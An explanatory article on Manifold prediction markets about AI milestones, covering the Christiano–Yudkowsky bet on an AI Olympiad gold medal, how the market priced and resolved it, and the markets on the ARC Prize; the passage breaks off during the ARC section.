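# Manifold markets on AI milestones: Olympiad gold, the ARC Prize and coding benchmarks

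## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet and the market built on it

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Since 2022 its users have bet on whether AI systems would reach milestones such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for secondary-school students; the ARC Prize, an award for software that works out the unfamiliar rules behind small visual puzzles; and set scores on programming tests. The Olympiad market grew out of a bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance.

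### How a Manifold market works

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*. Their launch post, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold Markets*, listed grants from the blogger Scott Alexander and from Christiano. Christiano had thus helped fund the site that would later host a market on his bet with Yudkowsky.

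Bettors on Manifold use mana (Ṁ), which they cannot convert to cash. The creator of a question writes the conditions for settling it, chooses a closing date, and decides the answer. Manifold lets creators use their own judgment, and its moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. A yes/no market normally resolves YES or NO, but it can also resolve to a percentage in between, or to N/A, which cancels the market and returns everyone's mana.

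Traders in such a market can buy YES shares, which pay Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, or NO shares, which do the reverse. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance and can buy YES shares at Ṁ0.50 expects to make Ṁ0.10 on each. Her buying pushes the price up, and she stops when she no longer expects a profit. This is why people read the price as a probability.

Traders on Manifold often bet against an automated market maker rather than another person. Manifold first matches a bet against limit orders, which are standing offers from other users at a fixed price, and sends the rest to the market maker, a pool of YES and NO shares with a formula for pricing them. The formula, as Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes it, holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the two share counts, with weights that depend on the probability the creator chose at the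 start. In a market that opens at 50%, the weights are equal, so the number of YES shares in the pool times the number of NO shares stays constant, and the price of YES is the NO count divided by the total.

Suppose the pool holds 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, so their product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader bets Ṁ50 on YES. Manifold turns each mana into one YES share and one NO share, which brings the pool to 150 of each. The market maker then gives the trader YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, that happens when 10,000 ÷ 150 = 66.7 YES shares remain, so the trader receives 83.3. The new price is 150 ÷ (150 + 66.7), or about 69%. Leaving fees aside, the trader paid an average of Ṁ0.60 a share, between the old price and the new one, and makes Ṁ33 if the answer is yes.

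The same Ṁ50 would have moved the price only from 50% to about 52% in a pool ten times as large. The price in a market with a small pool can therefore reflect the opinion of one person with a modest amount of mana.

### Mana locked up for years

Reading a price as a probability also assumes that traders don't mind waiting. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, gives the basic example of a trader who expects to make ten cents on a fifty-cent contract. She will gladly buy if the contract resolves tomorrow, but if it resolves in five years, she would do better with a bond. Manifold traders can't buy bonds with mana, but they can use it in other markets, many of which resolve much sooner.

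This biases long-dated prices towards 50%. In a market at 20%, a trader who thinks the price is two points too low stakes Ṁ0.20 on a YES share for an expected gain of Ṁ0.02, a return of 10%. A trader who thinks it is two points too high stakes Ṁ0.80 on a NO share for the same expected gain, a return of 2.5%. If both could earn 5% elsewhere in the meantime, only the first one trades, and the price drifts up. Above 50%, the same effect pulls the price down. Maresca credits this account to a 2012 model by Werner Antweiler.

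Estimates of the effect differ widely. Page and Clemen, who studied 1,787 markets on the real-money exchange Intrade in 2013, found a bias of between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders, compared four-day and two-year horizons, and found 0.72 points. Neither figure applies directly here. People also know less about distant events, and data from real markets do not separate that ignorance from the effect of the wait. The simulation does separate them, but its traders may be more rational than human ones. Even a few points would matter here, since Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were only eight points apart.

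Manifold's remedy was to lend users their stakes back. Under an older version of the rules, it returned 2% of a user's outstanding bets each day as an interest-free loan, which the user repaid on selling or when the market resolved. A bet of Ṁ1,000 returned Ṁ20 on the first day and Ṁ19.60 on the second. At that rate, the user got back half the stake in five weeks and about 87% in a hundred days. The rate has changed over time. Users commenting on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalled that it was 4% long ago, then 1.5%, then 1%.

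In *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay from January 2026, the Manifold user brod argues that loans help very little. His example is a fair Ṁ100 bet on a coin flip that pays out in a week, made by someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 to that person without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with daily loans of 1%.

A one-week bet understates how much loans help, though, because they have returned hardly any of the stake by the end of the week. The first bettors on the Olympiad faced a wait of roughly 1,300 days. Under the same formula, a fair bet of that length is worth about −Ṁ73 without loans and −Ṁ9 with them to a more patient trader who discounts by 0.1% a day, provided the trader never hits a borrowing limit. Brod is right that loans can never bring the figure to zero, and that interest payments could. Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest in January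 2026 but stopped soon afterwards. One reason given in Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) was that users had been creating fake markets to collect the interest.

### The exchange of November 2021

On 22 November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, published a long conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano. MIRI (2021) introduced it as a response to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year stretch before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already be transforming the world.

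Yudkowsky accepted the first half of that and rejected the second. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. He says an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only one hour earlier. He expected economic growth to continue at about 5% a year until the world abruptly ended.

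These views are hard to test in advance, as Christiano said with some frustration in the comments. He offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky liked. After some back-and-forth, they settled on automated theorem-proving, where Yudkowsky suspected he was the more bullish of the two. Christiano said the IMO Grand Challenge, a standing challenge to build an AI that wins an Olympiad gold medal, was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised at all if an AI met it in 2024.

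Christiano then put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, raised it to perhaps 2% after a bit more thought, and gave "<4%" for the end of 2025. A commenter mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of the challenge being won by 2025. Yudkowsky answered "at least 16%", excluding the official challenge's requirement that the developers publish the AI's code before the contest. He was predicting only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, not whether a company would release it.

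Christiano looked at Olympiad papers only after this. He went through the ten from 2011 to 2020 and asked how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. Four looked unlikely or probably impossible, four looked tough but possible, and he could imagine a machine managing the other two. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, so he raised his forecast for gold and applied his 4% forecast to a harder target.

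### Gold and the hardest problem

Christiano (2022) recorded the final forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, just after OpenAI announced a system that had solved some competition problems, including two from the IMO. He gave 8% to an AI winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of them. The developers had to have built the AI before the contest, and it had to work within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" to an AI winning gold and made no forecast about the hardest problem.

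The IMO sets three problems on each of two days, usually ordered from easy to hard, so the hardest is normally problem 3 or problem 6. Christiano wanted a rule for choosing between them that he could fix in advance. His rule picks problem 6, but switches to problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. The exceptions reflect what he thought computers were good at. Geometry problems can often be solved by brute calculation, while combinatorics problems tend to need an ad hoc idea, and he really did not expect a machine to solve those.

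A gold medal can be twice as likely as a solution to the hardest problem because gold doesn't require solving that problem. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of ten recent years, and five were enough in the others. A machine could get those from the easy problems 1 and 4, geometry, and the kinds of inequality and equation that can be solved mechanically. It also had four attempts, so a fairly ordinary theorem prover might win gold by luck if one of the four exams happened to suit computers.

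Commenters disputed the ratio in both directions. A former IMO silver medallist, who had also served on the jury of a harder competition, thought gold should be further ahead of the hardest problem. He noted that the five easiest problems in 2015 were two geometry problems that could be attacked by brute force, an easy combinatorics problem, a number-theory equation and a functional equation. A purpose-built system might score 35 points out of 42 on them with no hope of solving problem 6. Another commenter thought the hardest problem was the better bet, because the committee picks problems that are hard for people. Problem 3 of 2005, for example, has a one-line proof once somebody has written the right software routine.

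Christiano conceded much of the second point. He guessed that there was something like a 10% chance that a three-variable inequality would appear in the hardest slot in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That scenario alone comes to 5%, which suggests his 4% forecast was too low, but he left it unchanged because he had promised not to revise it.

### What a win was worth

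Both men thought gold was unlikely, so the bet can only be judged by comparing the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of what Christiano called epistemic credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. An observer who initially trusted them equally would end up trusting Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano in the first case, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky in the second.

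The lopsided payoffs are fair, since Yudkowsky took the side that both of them expected to lose, but they mean that Christiano would need seven or eight such wins to make up for one loss. They also mean that neither could expect to gain much. If the true probability was 16%, Yudkowsky's expected gain was about 0.05 bits, and if it was 8%, Christiano's was about 0.04 bits. Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

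He also said in advance how a gold medal would change his own views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky expected, might rise from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second slightly more than doubles them, which is about as far as he thought an onlooker might move towards Yudkowsky. He would change his views somewhat less if the AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won bronze or silver.

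These are large shifts for a test he described as "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He said the question had little bearing on whether one can extrapolate trends, because there was almost no trend, or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem-proving.

One reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the Olympiad question, so a win shouldn't make anyone trust Yudkowsky twice as much. The reader would adjust by a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did. Christiano answered that his figures followed from treating the two of them as competing experts and reweighting them after each result. But he agreed that there were good reasons to adjust less. The result would overlap with other evidence about the two men, and the bet compared a few hours of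 each man's thinking, while people want to know whose picture of AI is right. He moved the claim to a footnote and granted that it was unreasonable as a prescription.

The bit is a sound score for the two forecasts, but a poor measure of how well Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast in general. A comment Christiano later left under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market that came out of the bet, supports this. He wrote that his first guesses in 2021 were a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are, made worse because Yudkowsky had picked out the claim he most disagreed with. Christiano thought this had lowered his final number. He did not offer it as a full excuse, since public progress in AI mathematics had also come in near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

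### Chen's market

Austin Chen set up the market in response to the February post and announced it in the post's comments. He also translated the epistemic credit into mana, with both men starting with Ṁ1,000 and Christiano staking Ṁ333 against Yudkowsky's Ṁ37. If an AI wins gold, Christiano ends with Ṁ667 and Yudkowsky with Ṁ1,333, a ratio of one to two. If none does, Christiano ends with Ṁ1,037 and Yudkowsky with Ṁ963.

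The early prices were far above both forecasts. One trader reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%, which he called "a steal on the merits", but even 40% was two and a half times Yudkowsky's number. Another commenter later said the market had behaved oddly in its first days. The market probably opened under an earlier pricing system, which Manifold used for yes/no questions created before 15 March 2022. As Grugett explains in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, the price in that system was the square of the number of YES shares divided by the sum of the squares of the numbers of YES and NO shares. Winners split the pool, so a trader could not know his exact payout when he bought.

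The trader also complained that the bet would mostly lock up his money. At 40% a NO share costs about Ṁ0.60. With a fixed payout, a buyer who agreed with Yudkowsky would expect a 40% return and one who agreed with Christiano 53%, but both might have to wait until the end of 2025. On a new site full of short-term questions, that was not obviously a good use of mana. Chen agreed that this was a problem with long-term markets and listed some tentative fixes, including small interest-free loans, loans against the value of long-term bets, side markets on what the price would be at an earlier date, and a fee on idle balances. The lock-up does push the price up, but a handful of traders in a small pool could have produced the high opening price just as well.

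Chen quoted the two forecasts from Christiano's post in the market's terms and added that it would resolve YES "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge that an AI has succeeded". This meant Chen did not have to judge mathematical proofs himself. It also meant that traders were betting on what Yudkowsky or Christiano would acknowledge, and the two had made slightly different predictions. Later edits limited the qualifying contests to those of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025".

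Christiano spelled out his side before the 2025 contest. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold, with no partial credit and within 4.5 hours for each day's paper. The proofs could be in ordinary language or a formal, computer-checkable one. The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. Yudkowsky had spoken only of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which might allow a company to try the same problems in December. Christiano would have given that version a 10% chance instead of 8%. He also noted that, because the market's wording included "either", it would probably resolve YES if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, even though Christiano had been forecasting a different event. AI systems reached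 the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

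## How the Olympiad market moved and was settled

Austin Chen's market jumped in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its software had solved four of the six problems from that month's Olympiad. Its score of 28 out of 42 was enough for a silver medal. The market's page on Manifold shows a rise of 20 percentage points next to a leaked and later retracted article about the result, and a rise of 30 next to the announcement itself. Shortly afterwards the price was about 69%.

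DeepMind had used two specialised systems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the only geometry problem. People had first translated the problems into formal language. According to DeepMind, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, so they would have exceeded the bet's time limit even with a gold score.

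One trader suspected that the translators had given AlphaProof too much help. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number with a certain property, and the formal statement that AlphaProof proved already contained the answer, 2. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom DeepMind had asked to evaluate the solutions, explained that AlphaProof had found the answer itself. It generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many of them with simple counterexamples, and worked on the few left.

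AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestants did, but this did not beat Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem, even setting aside the time it took. When problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics, as they were here, his rule picks problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. The exception worked as he had intended. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof solved problem 6 by repeatedly applying the given property in a long case-by-case analysis, and problem 3 did not seem to have a solution of that kind.

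In the autumn of 2024, traders placed limit orders of Ṁ10,000 at 70% and 72%. The price reached 85% in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. One trader found this odd because AlphaProof, which had caused the earlier jump, had "made no noise" since July, and models like o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs. Others replied that o3 gave the market a second way to resolve YES. By this time, a bet of Ṁ5,000 moved the price only from 81% to 82%.

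### The fall to 45%

By 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, the price was down to 45%. A stricter market on the same contest, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, had fallen similarly, from 77% at the end of January to 44% on 1 July and 38% on 9 July.

Much of the traders' discussion concerned the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format as the IMO. In the spring a trader posted an evaluation in which leading language models scored under 5% on it. This puzzled people because the same models were doing well on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. A trader called Bayesian explained that developers had mostly trained the models on problems with short answers, so the models had learned shortcuts. FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, while Olympiad graders read the whole argument and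 give at most one point out of seven for a correct answer without a proof.

The stricter market fell despite better news from Google. Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% on the same USAMO problems within two weeks of the contest, although one sceptic pointed out that the model was released after the problems were. In May Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini, had solved one of the harder USAMO problems.

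Traders on Manifold also doubted that AI could solve combinatorics problems, or that DeepMind could cut three days of computing to 4.5 hours. Some thought the Olympiad's jury might deliberately choose problems that language models get wrong. Others replied that the jury only wants a good test for students, who can't use models. One trader bet on NO after hearing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, and suspected Tao had inside information.

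It was also possible that no company would try. One forecaster recalled that the lack of news about any attempt had pushed the odds from 50% down to about 26% in the week before the result, while another remembered a price of around 40%. Such prices reflect what forecasters expect companies to do as well as what they think AI can do, and poor USAMO scores are evidence only about AI's ability.

### What would count as a win

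Part of the uncertainty was whether an attempt made after the contest but before the end of 2025 would count. Olympiad solutions appear online almost immediately, and a trader called pietrokc argued that any model available in December would have seen them in training, so the market would depend on whether two people thought the test was fair.

Austin Chen wrote on Manifold in 2024 that the deadline was the end of 2025 unless Yudkowsky said otherwise, and that he would let the two men confer before resolving YES on only one man's word. The stricter market avoided this difficulty by requiring reliable reports by 20 August and excluding any AI that had seen the Olympiad problems beforehand. Its lower price in July may partly reflect this difference.

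In January 2025 a trader proposed counting a gold score by o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, on the 2024 problems if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman, who had just bet Ṁ10,000 on NO, objected that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

The full terms he posted shortly before that contest also defined a single attempt within the 4.5 hours a day. The AI could write many drafts of a proof and pick its favourite, but it had to submit a single proof for grading. A company could not pick the best of many full-length attempts, but it could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and let an automatic rule choose between them. If a hundred companies made one attempt each, a single success would be enough.

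If a company didn't say how long its system had spent on the problems it failed to solve, his rule was to assume that the system had split its time equally among the problems still unsolved. For example, if a system solved problem 4 almost instantly and problem 5 in two hours but failed on problem 6, the two harder problems would get 2.25 hours each, so problem 5 would count. It would not count if it had taken three hours.

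Christiano expected companies to grade their own proofs, and he was willing to accept their conclusions if they looked defensible. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted its system after a failure. After a longer delay, he would start to worry that the company had tuned its system to the problems. Yudkowsky did not set out comparable terms. In a reply that is evidently his, he said he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled and, he hoped, to write it up.

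### Two scores of 35

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5, and Austin Chen's market rose to 93%. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold, and worked in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Both companies said their systems had kept to the students' time limits.

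Only Google officially entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). IMO coordinators graded its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists, whom GDN Online called external, grade each proof independently and then agree on a final score. It also published the proofs, so anyone could check them.

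By the companies' accounts, both results met Christiano's terms. Each included five complete solutions and was announced within a week of the contest. Google had given Gemini good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad mathematics, but Christiano's terms ruled out only adjustments made after seeing the exam. The ban on picking among attempts was the hardest condition to check. OpenAI disclosed little about its set-up, and official graders confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but not how Google produced them.

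Tao raised a broader objection of this kind. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions, lets the students use software and work together, and submits only their best solution. If nobody finds a good one, the leader quietly withdraws the team. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its methods in advance.

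One reply was that these details matter a great deal for ranking AI systems, but much less for judging how impressive it is that an AI wrote the proofs at all, since almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of the help on Tao's list. That seems right. Christiano's terms for the bet had already decided several of Tao's cases. They excluded extra time and people picking the best attempt, but allowed a system to explore many ideas in parallel. They also allowed other companies to fail in private, because he was forecasting whether any AI would succeed.

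Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved YES. His 4% forecast still held up. Problem 6 of 2025 counted as the hardest problem under his rule because it was combinatorics, and neither system solved it. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, said the model "knew" it had no correct solution.

Christiano also hadn't expected general-purpose language models to win gold in a year when it took five full solutions. He had worried that a theorem prover might get lucky in a year with a low cutoff.

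### How hard were the five problems?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability because the exam happened to be a poor test of it. The argument uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 30 is medium-hard and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
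| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the same route as people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or less. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 at the USAMO, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve problem 3 in four tries. The exam therefore showed that AI ability was somewhere between 25 and 50, which people could already have worked out.

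Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The two systems submitted one proof for each problem, and none of the five had a logical gap. No program can check proofs written in ordinary language, so the result suggested that models might become reliable in other fields where checking is hard.

The argument is convincing about mathematical ability, but the result was more surprising than it implies. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a really creative solution. Two models solved problem 3. This was partly luck, because the problem was unusually easy for its position and more than 15% of contestants solved it. But Epoch AI had also expected any gold to come from AlphaProof, giving it a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released a result. It thought a language model would most likely get a bronze or silver.

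### Other markets on the same contest

Small differences in wording led to different outcomes in other markets. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that at least some outsiders could use before the contest. Its creator, Lovre, resolved it NO on 29 July, citing an evaluation in which the best public model scored about 31%.

A trader objected that researchers had just got gold-level answers from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by using a scaffold (prompts and control code around the model). Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled repeatedly, and that anyone who can look up the solutions can nudge a model towards them. He offered to pay YES bettors twice their lost winnings if exactly the same method got one of the 2025 models to gold on the 2025 problems and to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems.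 The 2026 problems made this a sensible test, because they didn't exist yet and nobody could have tuned the method to them.

Traders had anticipated the distinction. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which accepted only models already released or described in detail, was at 12% by 4 July, far below Austin Chen's market. It had only nine traders, so the exact figure means little. Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, which asked whether AI would match the top human score, was at 26% by 14 March. Five students scored 42 that July, seven points more than either AI. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* asked only whether AI would win gold in each of several subjects, and its mathematics answer resolved YES.

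Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version of Austin Chen's market, in a currency that users could redeem for cash prizes. It cancelled that version on 9 December 2024, seven months before the contest, while the play-money market continued. The explanation on Manifold was that the criteria were not good enough for a sweepstakes market and that the site had converted this one in haste.

On Polymarket, a prediction exchange where people bet real money, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on a similar question. According to Struct, a site that tracks such trades, the question was whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025, but the contract needed either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a separate prize, to show that an AI had won. In the last trades NO shares cost 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain that the July results would not count.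 Months earlier, someone on Manifold had noticed that real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another trader guessed, more or less correctly, that those markets covered a narrower question.

### Other forecasters

Most other forecasters had expected gold to take longer. On Metaculus, the median date for an AI gold medal fell from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. Under the scoring Christiano proposed for the bet, Yudkowsky's 16% scores one bit better than Christiano's forecast and about 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters'.

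People building the systems were also surprised. Wei had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of much easier competition problems, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Manifold's traders did better than these groups, with a price of about 40% in early 2022, although locked-up mana and a small pool may have inflated it. Three days before the contest, after three years of rapid progress, the price was only five points higher. Benjamin Todd, a writer, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that forecasters generally had also underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

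### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, AI systems solved all six problems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said companies received the problems only after the students had finished, worked within a time limit and without human help, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other AI models himself, and all four scored a perfect 42.

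A perfect score includes the hardest problem, so AI passed Christiano's tougher test one year after his forecast ended. A gold-level score had also become cheap to produce. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool maker Cline, describes the company's test of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download. It scored 30 points, and gold required 29. The run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 of the cost of a run with Claude Fable 5.

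Polymarket had reused its old terms for 2026. By 12 June, a month before the contest, a YES share cost 82 cents, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Even if an AI got a perfect score, those shares would not pay out unless one of the two named prizes also showed an AI winner.

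## The ARC Prize markets

Eligibility rules mattered in a few of the Olympiad markets but decided nearly all of the ARC Prize markets. In 2024 and 2025, the AI systems that made the news scored far higher than any eligible entry, so traders who correctly predicted AI's progress could still lose their bets.

### The test and the prize

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and then a new grid to which the solver must apply the same rule. Here is an invented task, much easier than the real ones, with a number for each colour and 0 for an empty cell:

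```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 4     4 4 4      0 3 0
2 0 0  →  2 2 2      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 1
```

In both examples, the coloured cell spreads across its row. The test grid has two coloured cells, so the answer is a top row of 3s, an empty middle row and a bottom row of 1s. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right.

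Every task has a different rule, so a solver can't learn one trick and reuse it. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the tasks need no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting, which children typically acquire before age four.

The ARC Prize began in June 2024, with a Grand Prize of $600,000 for the first team to score 85%. The score must come from a program submitted to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which runs it on hidden tasks. The program has no internet access, so it can't send the tasks to a model like GPT or Claude on a company's servers. It is also limited to about $50 of computing per submission in 2025, and half that in 2024. Winners must publish their code, and the 2025 rules from the contest's organiser, ARC Prize (2025), required them to do so before they learned their final scores.

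Commercial models have a separate leaderboard, which carried no prize money. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the leaderboard allows internet access and much more computing power than the contest, and uses a different set of "semi-private" tasks to keep the contest's own tasks from leaking.

### Pfau's markets and o3

Jacob Pfau created two Manifold markets on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize, one by the end of 2024 and the other by the end of 2025. In the comments on the second, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, someone asked an optimist why he expected 85% when the best score was about 30%. The optimist said his view was mostly "vibes based". He reasoned that the tasks seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and there was status in beating the test.

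In November 2024, a trader gave a better reason to buy YES by posting a paper on test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on each new task's examples before answering it. A fairly small model got 53% of ARC's public tasks right this way. Combined with programs that search for each task's rule, it got 62%, about the same as the average person. The trader bought YES at 54%.

The year's contest ended that month without a Grand Prize winner. ARC Prize (2024) put the top eligible score at 53.5%, by the ARChitects team. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize. Pfau's first market therefore had to resolve NO under its terms. Traders had expected this. Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* links to a market on a 2024 award that had fallen to 4%.

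The second market was at 49% by 16 December 2024. Four days later, ARC Prize reported a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, the reasoning model that also lifted the Olympiad market. An early version of the model, later known as o3-preview, scored about 75% with less computing power and 88% with more. The higher score passed the 85% threshold but couldn't win the prize, because o3 was a closed model, it used far more computing power than the contest allowed, and the score came from the separate leaderboard.

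By 23 February 2025 the price was 57%, only eight points higher. A small rise was sensible because closed models didn't count, as traders had already noted in the comments. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had made a separate market that allowed closed models. But o3 did show that a machine could do the tasks. A commenter also noted that a team could bring o3's abilities to the contest through distillation, which means training a small open model on a large model's answers.

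### The switch to ARC-AGI-2

By then, ARC Prize had said it would replace the tasks. The hidden set had only 100 tasks, unchanged since 2019, and entrants had made around 10,000 submissions that were tested on them, so programs might have become tuned to those tasks. Teams in a 2020 contest had also collectively solved 49 of the 100 by brute-force search, which suggested that many of the tasks didn't need much reasoning.

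ARC Prize announced the harder ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and moved the Grand Prize, now $700,000, to the new version. The original became known as ARC-AGI-1. The new tasks were harder for people too. The average tester solved about 60%, although small groups of testers could together solve every task. One Manifold trader tried several of the public tasks and solved over 90%, allowing himself five minutes and two attempts for each.

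Pfau had planned for such a change. His terms said that if the organisers altered the requirements in 2025, the question would stay the same, with the bar at 85%. The market's title was later changed to include "(v1, 2024 dataset)". This protected YES bettors from a harder test, but it also tied their bets to a contest that no longer existed. A team could still have solved 85% of the old tasks, but ARC Prize no longer offered a Grand Prize for doing so.

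The probability fell to single digits, with 9% on one Manifold listing and 7% on another. AI systems were improving at ARC throughout, so the fall reflected the change of contest. Nobody claimed a Grand Prize on either version in 2025, and under Pfau's terms the second market also had to resolve NO.

Some traders thought the switch was unfair before it happened. One hoped the organisers had warned entrants "at least in fine print", because people had put a lot of work into solving the old tasks.

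A similar Manifold market, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, instead switched to the new version when the prize did. It was at 53% in February 2025 and 9% by 24 November. Even 9% was too high, because the contest had closed to entries three weeks earlier and the best entry would score 24%.

### The trader who bet on the wrong models

In July 2025, just after OpenAI's Olympiad result, one trader thought he had found a general way to make money on Manifold. He argued that when models score 30% on a test, people say 80% is years away, even though 30% already proves that the models can do that kind of task. He proposed looking for hard tests on which AI already scored above 10% and betting on faster progress than the market expected. ARC-AGI-2 seemed the obvious test to bet on.

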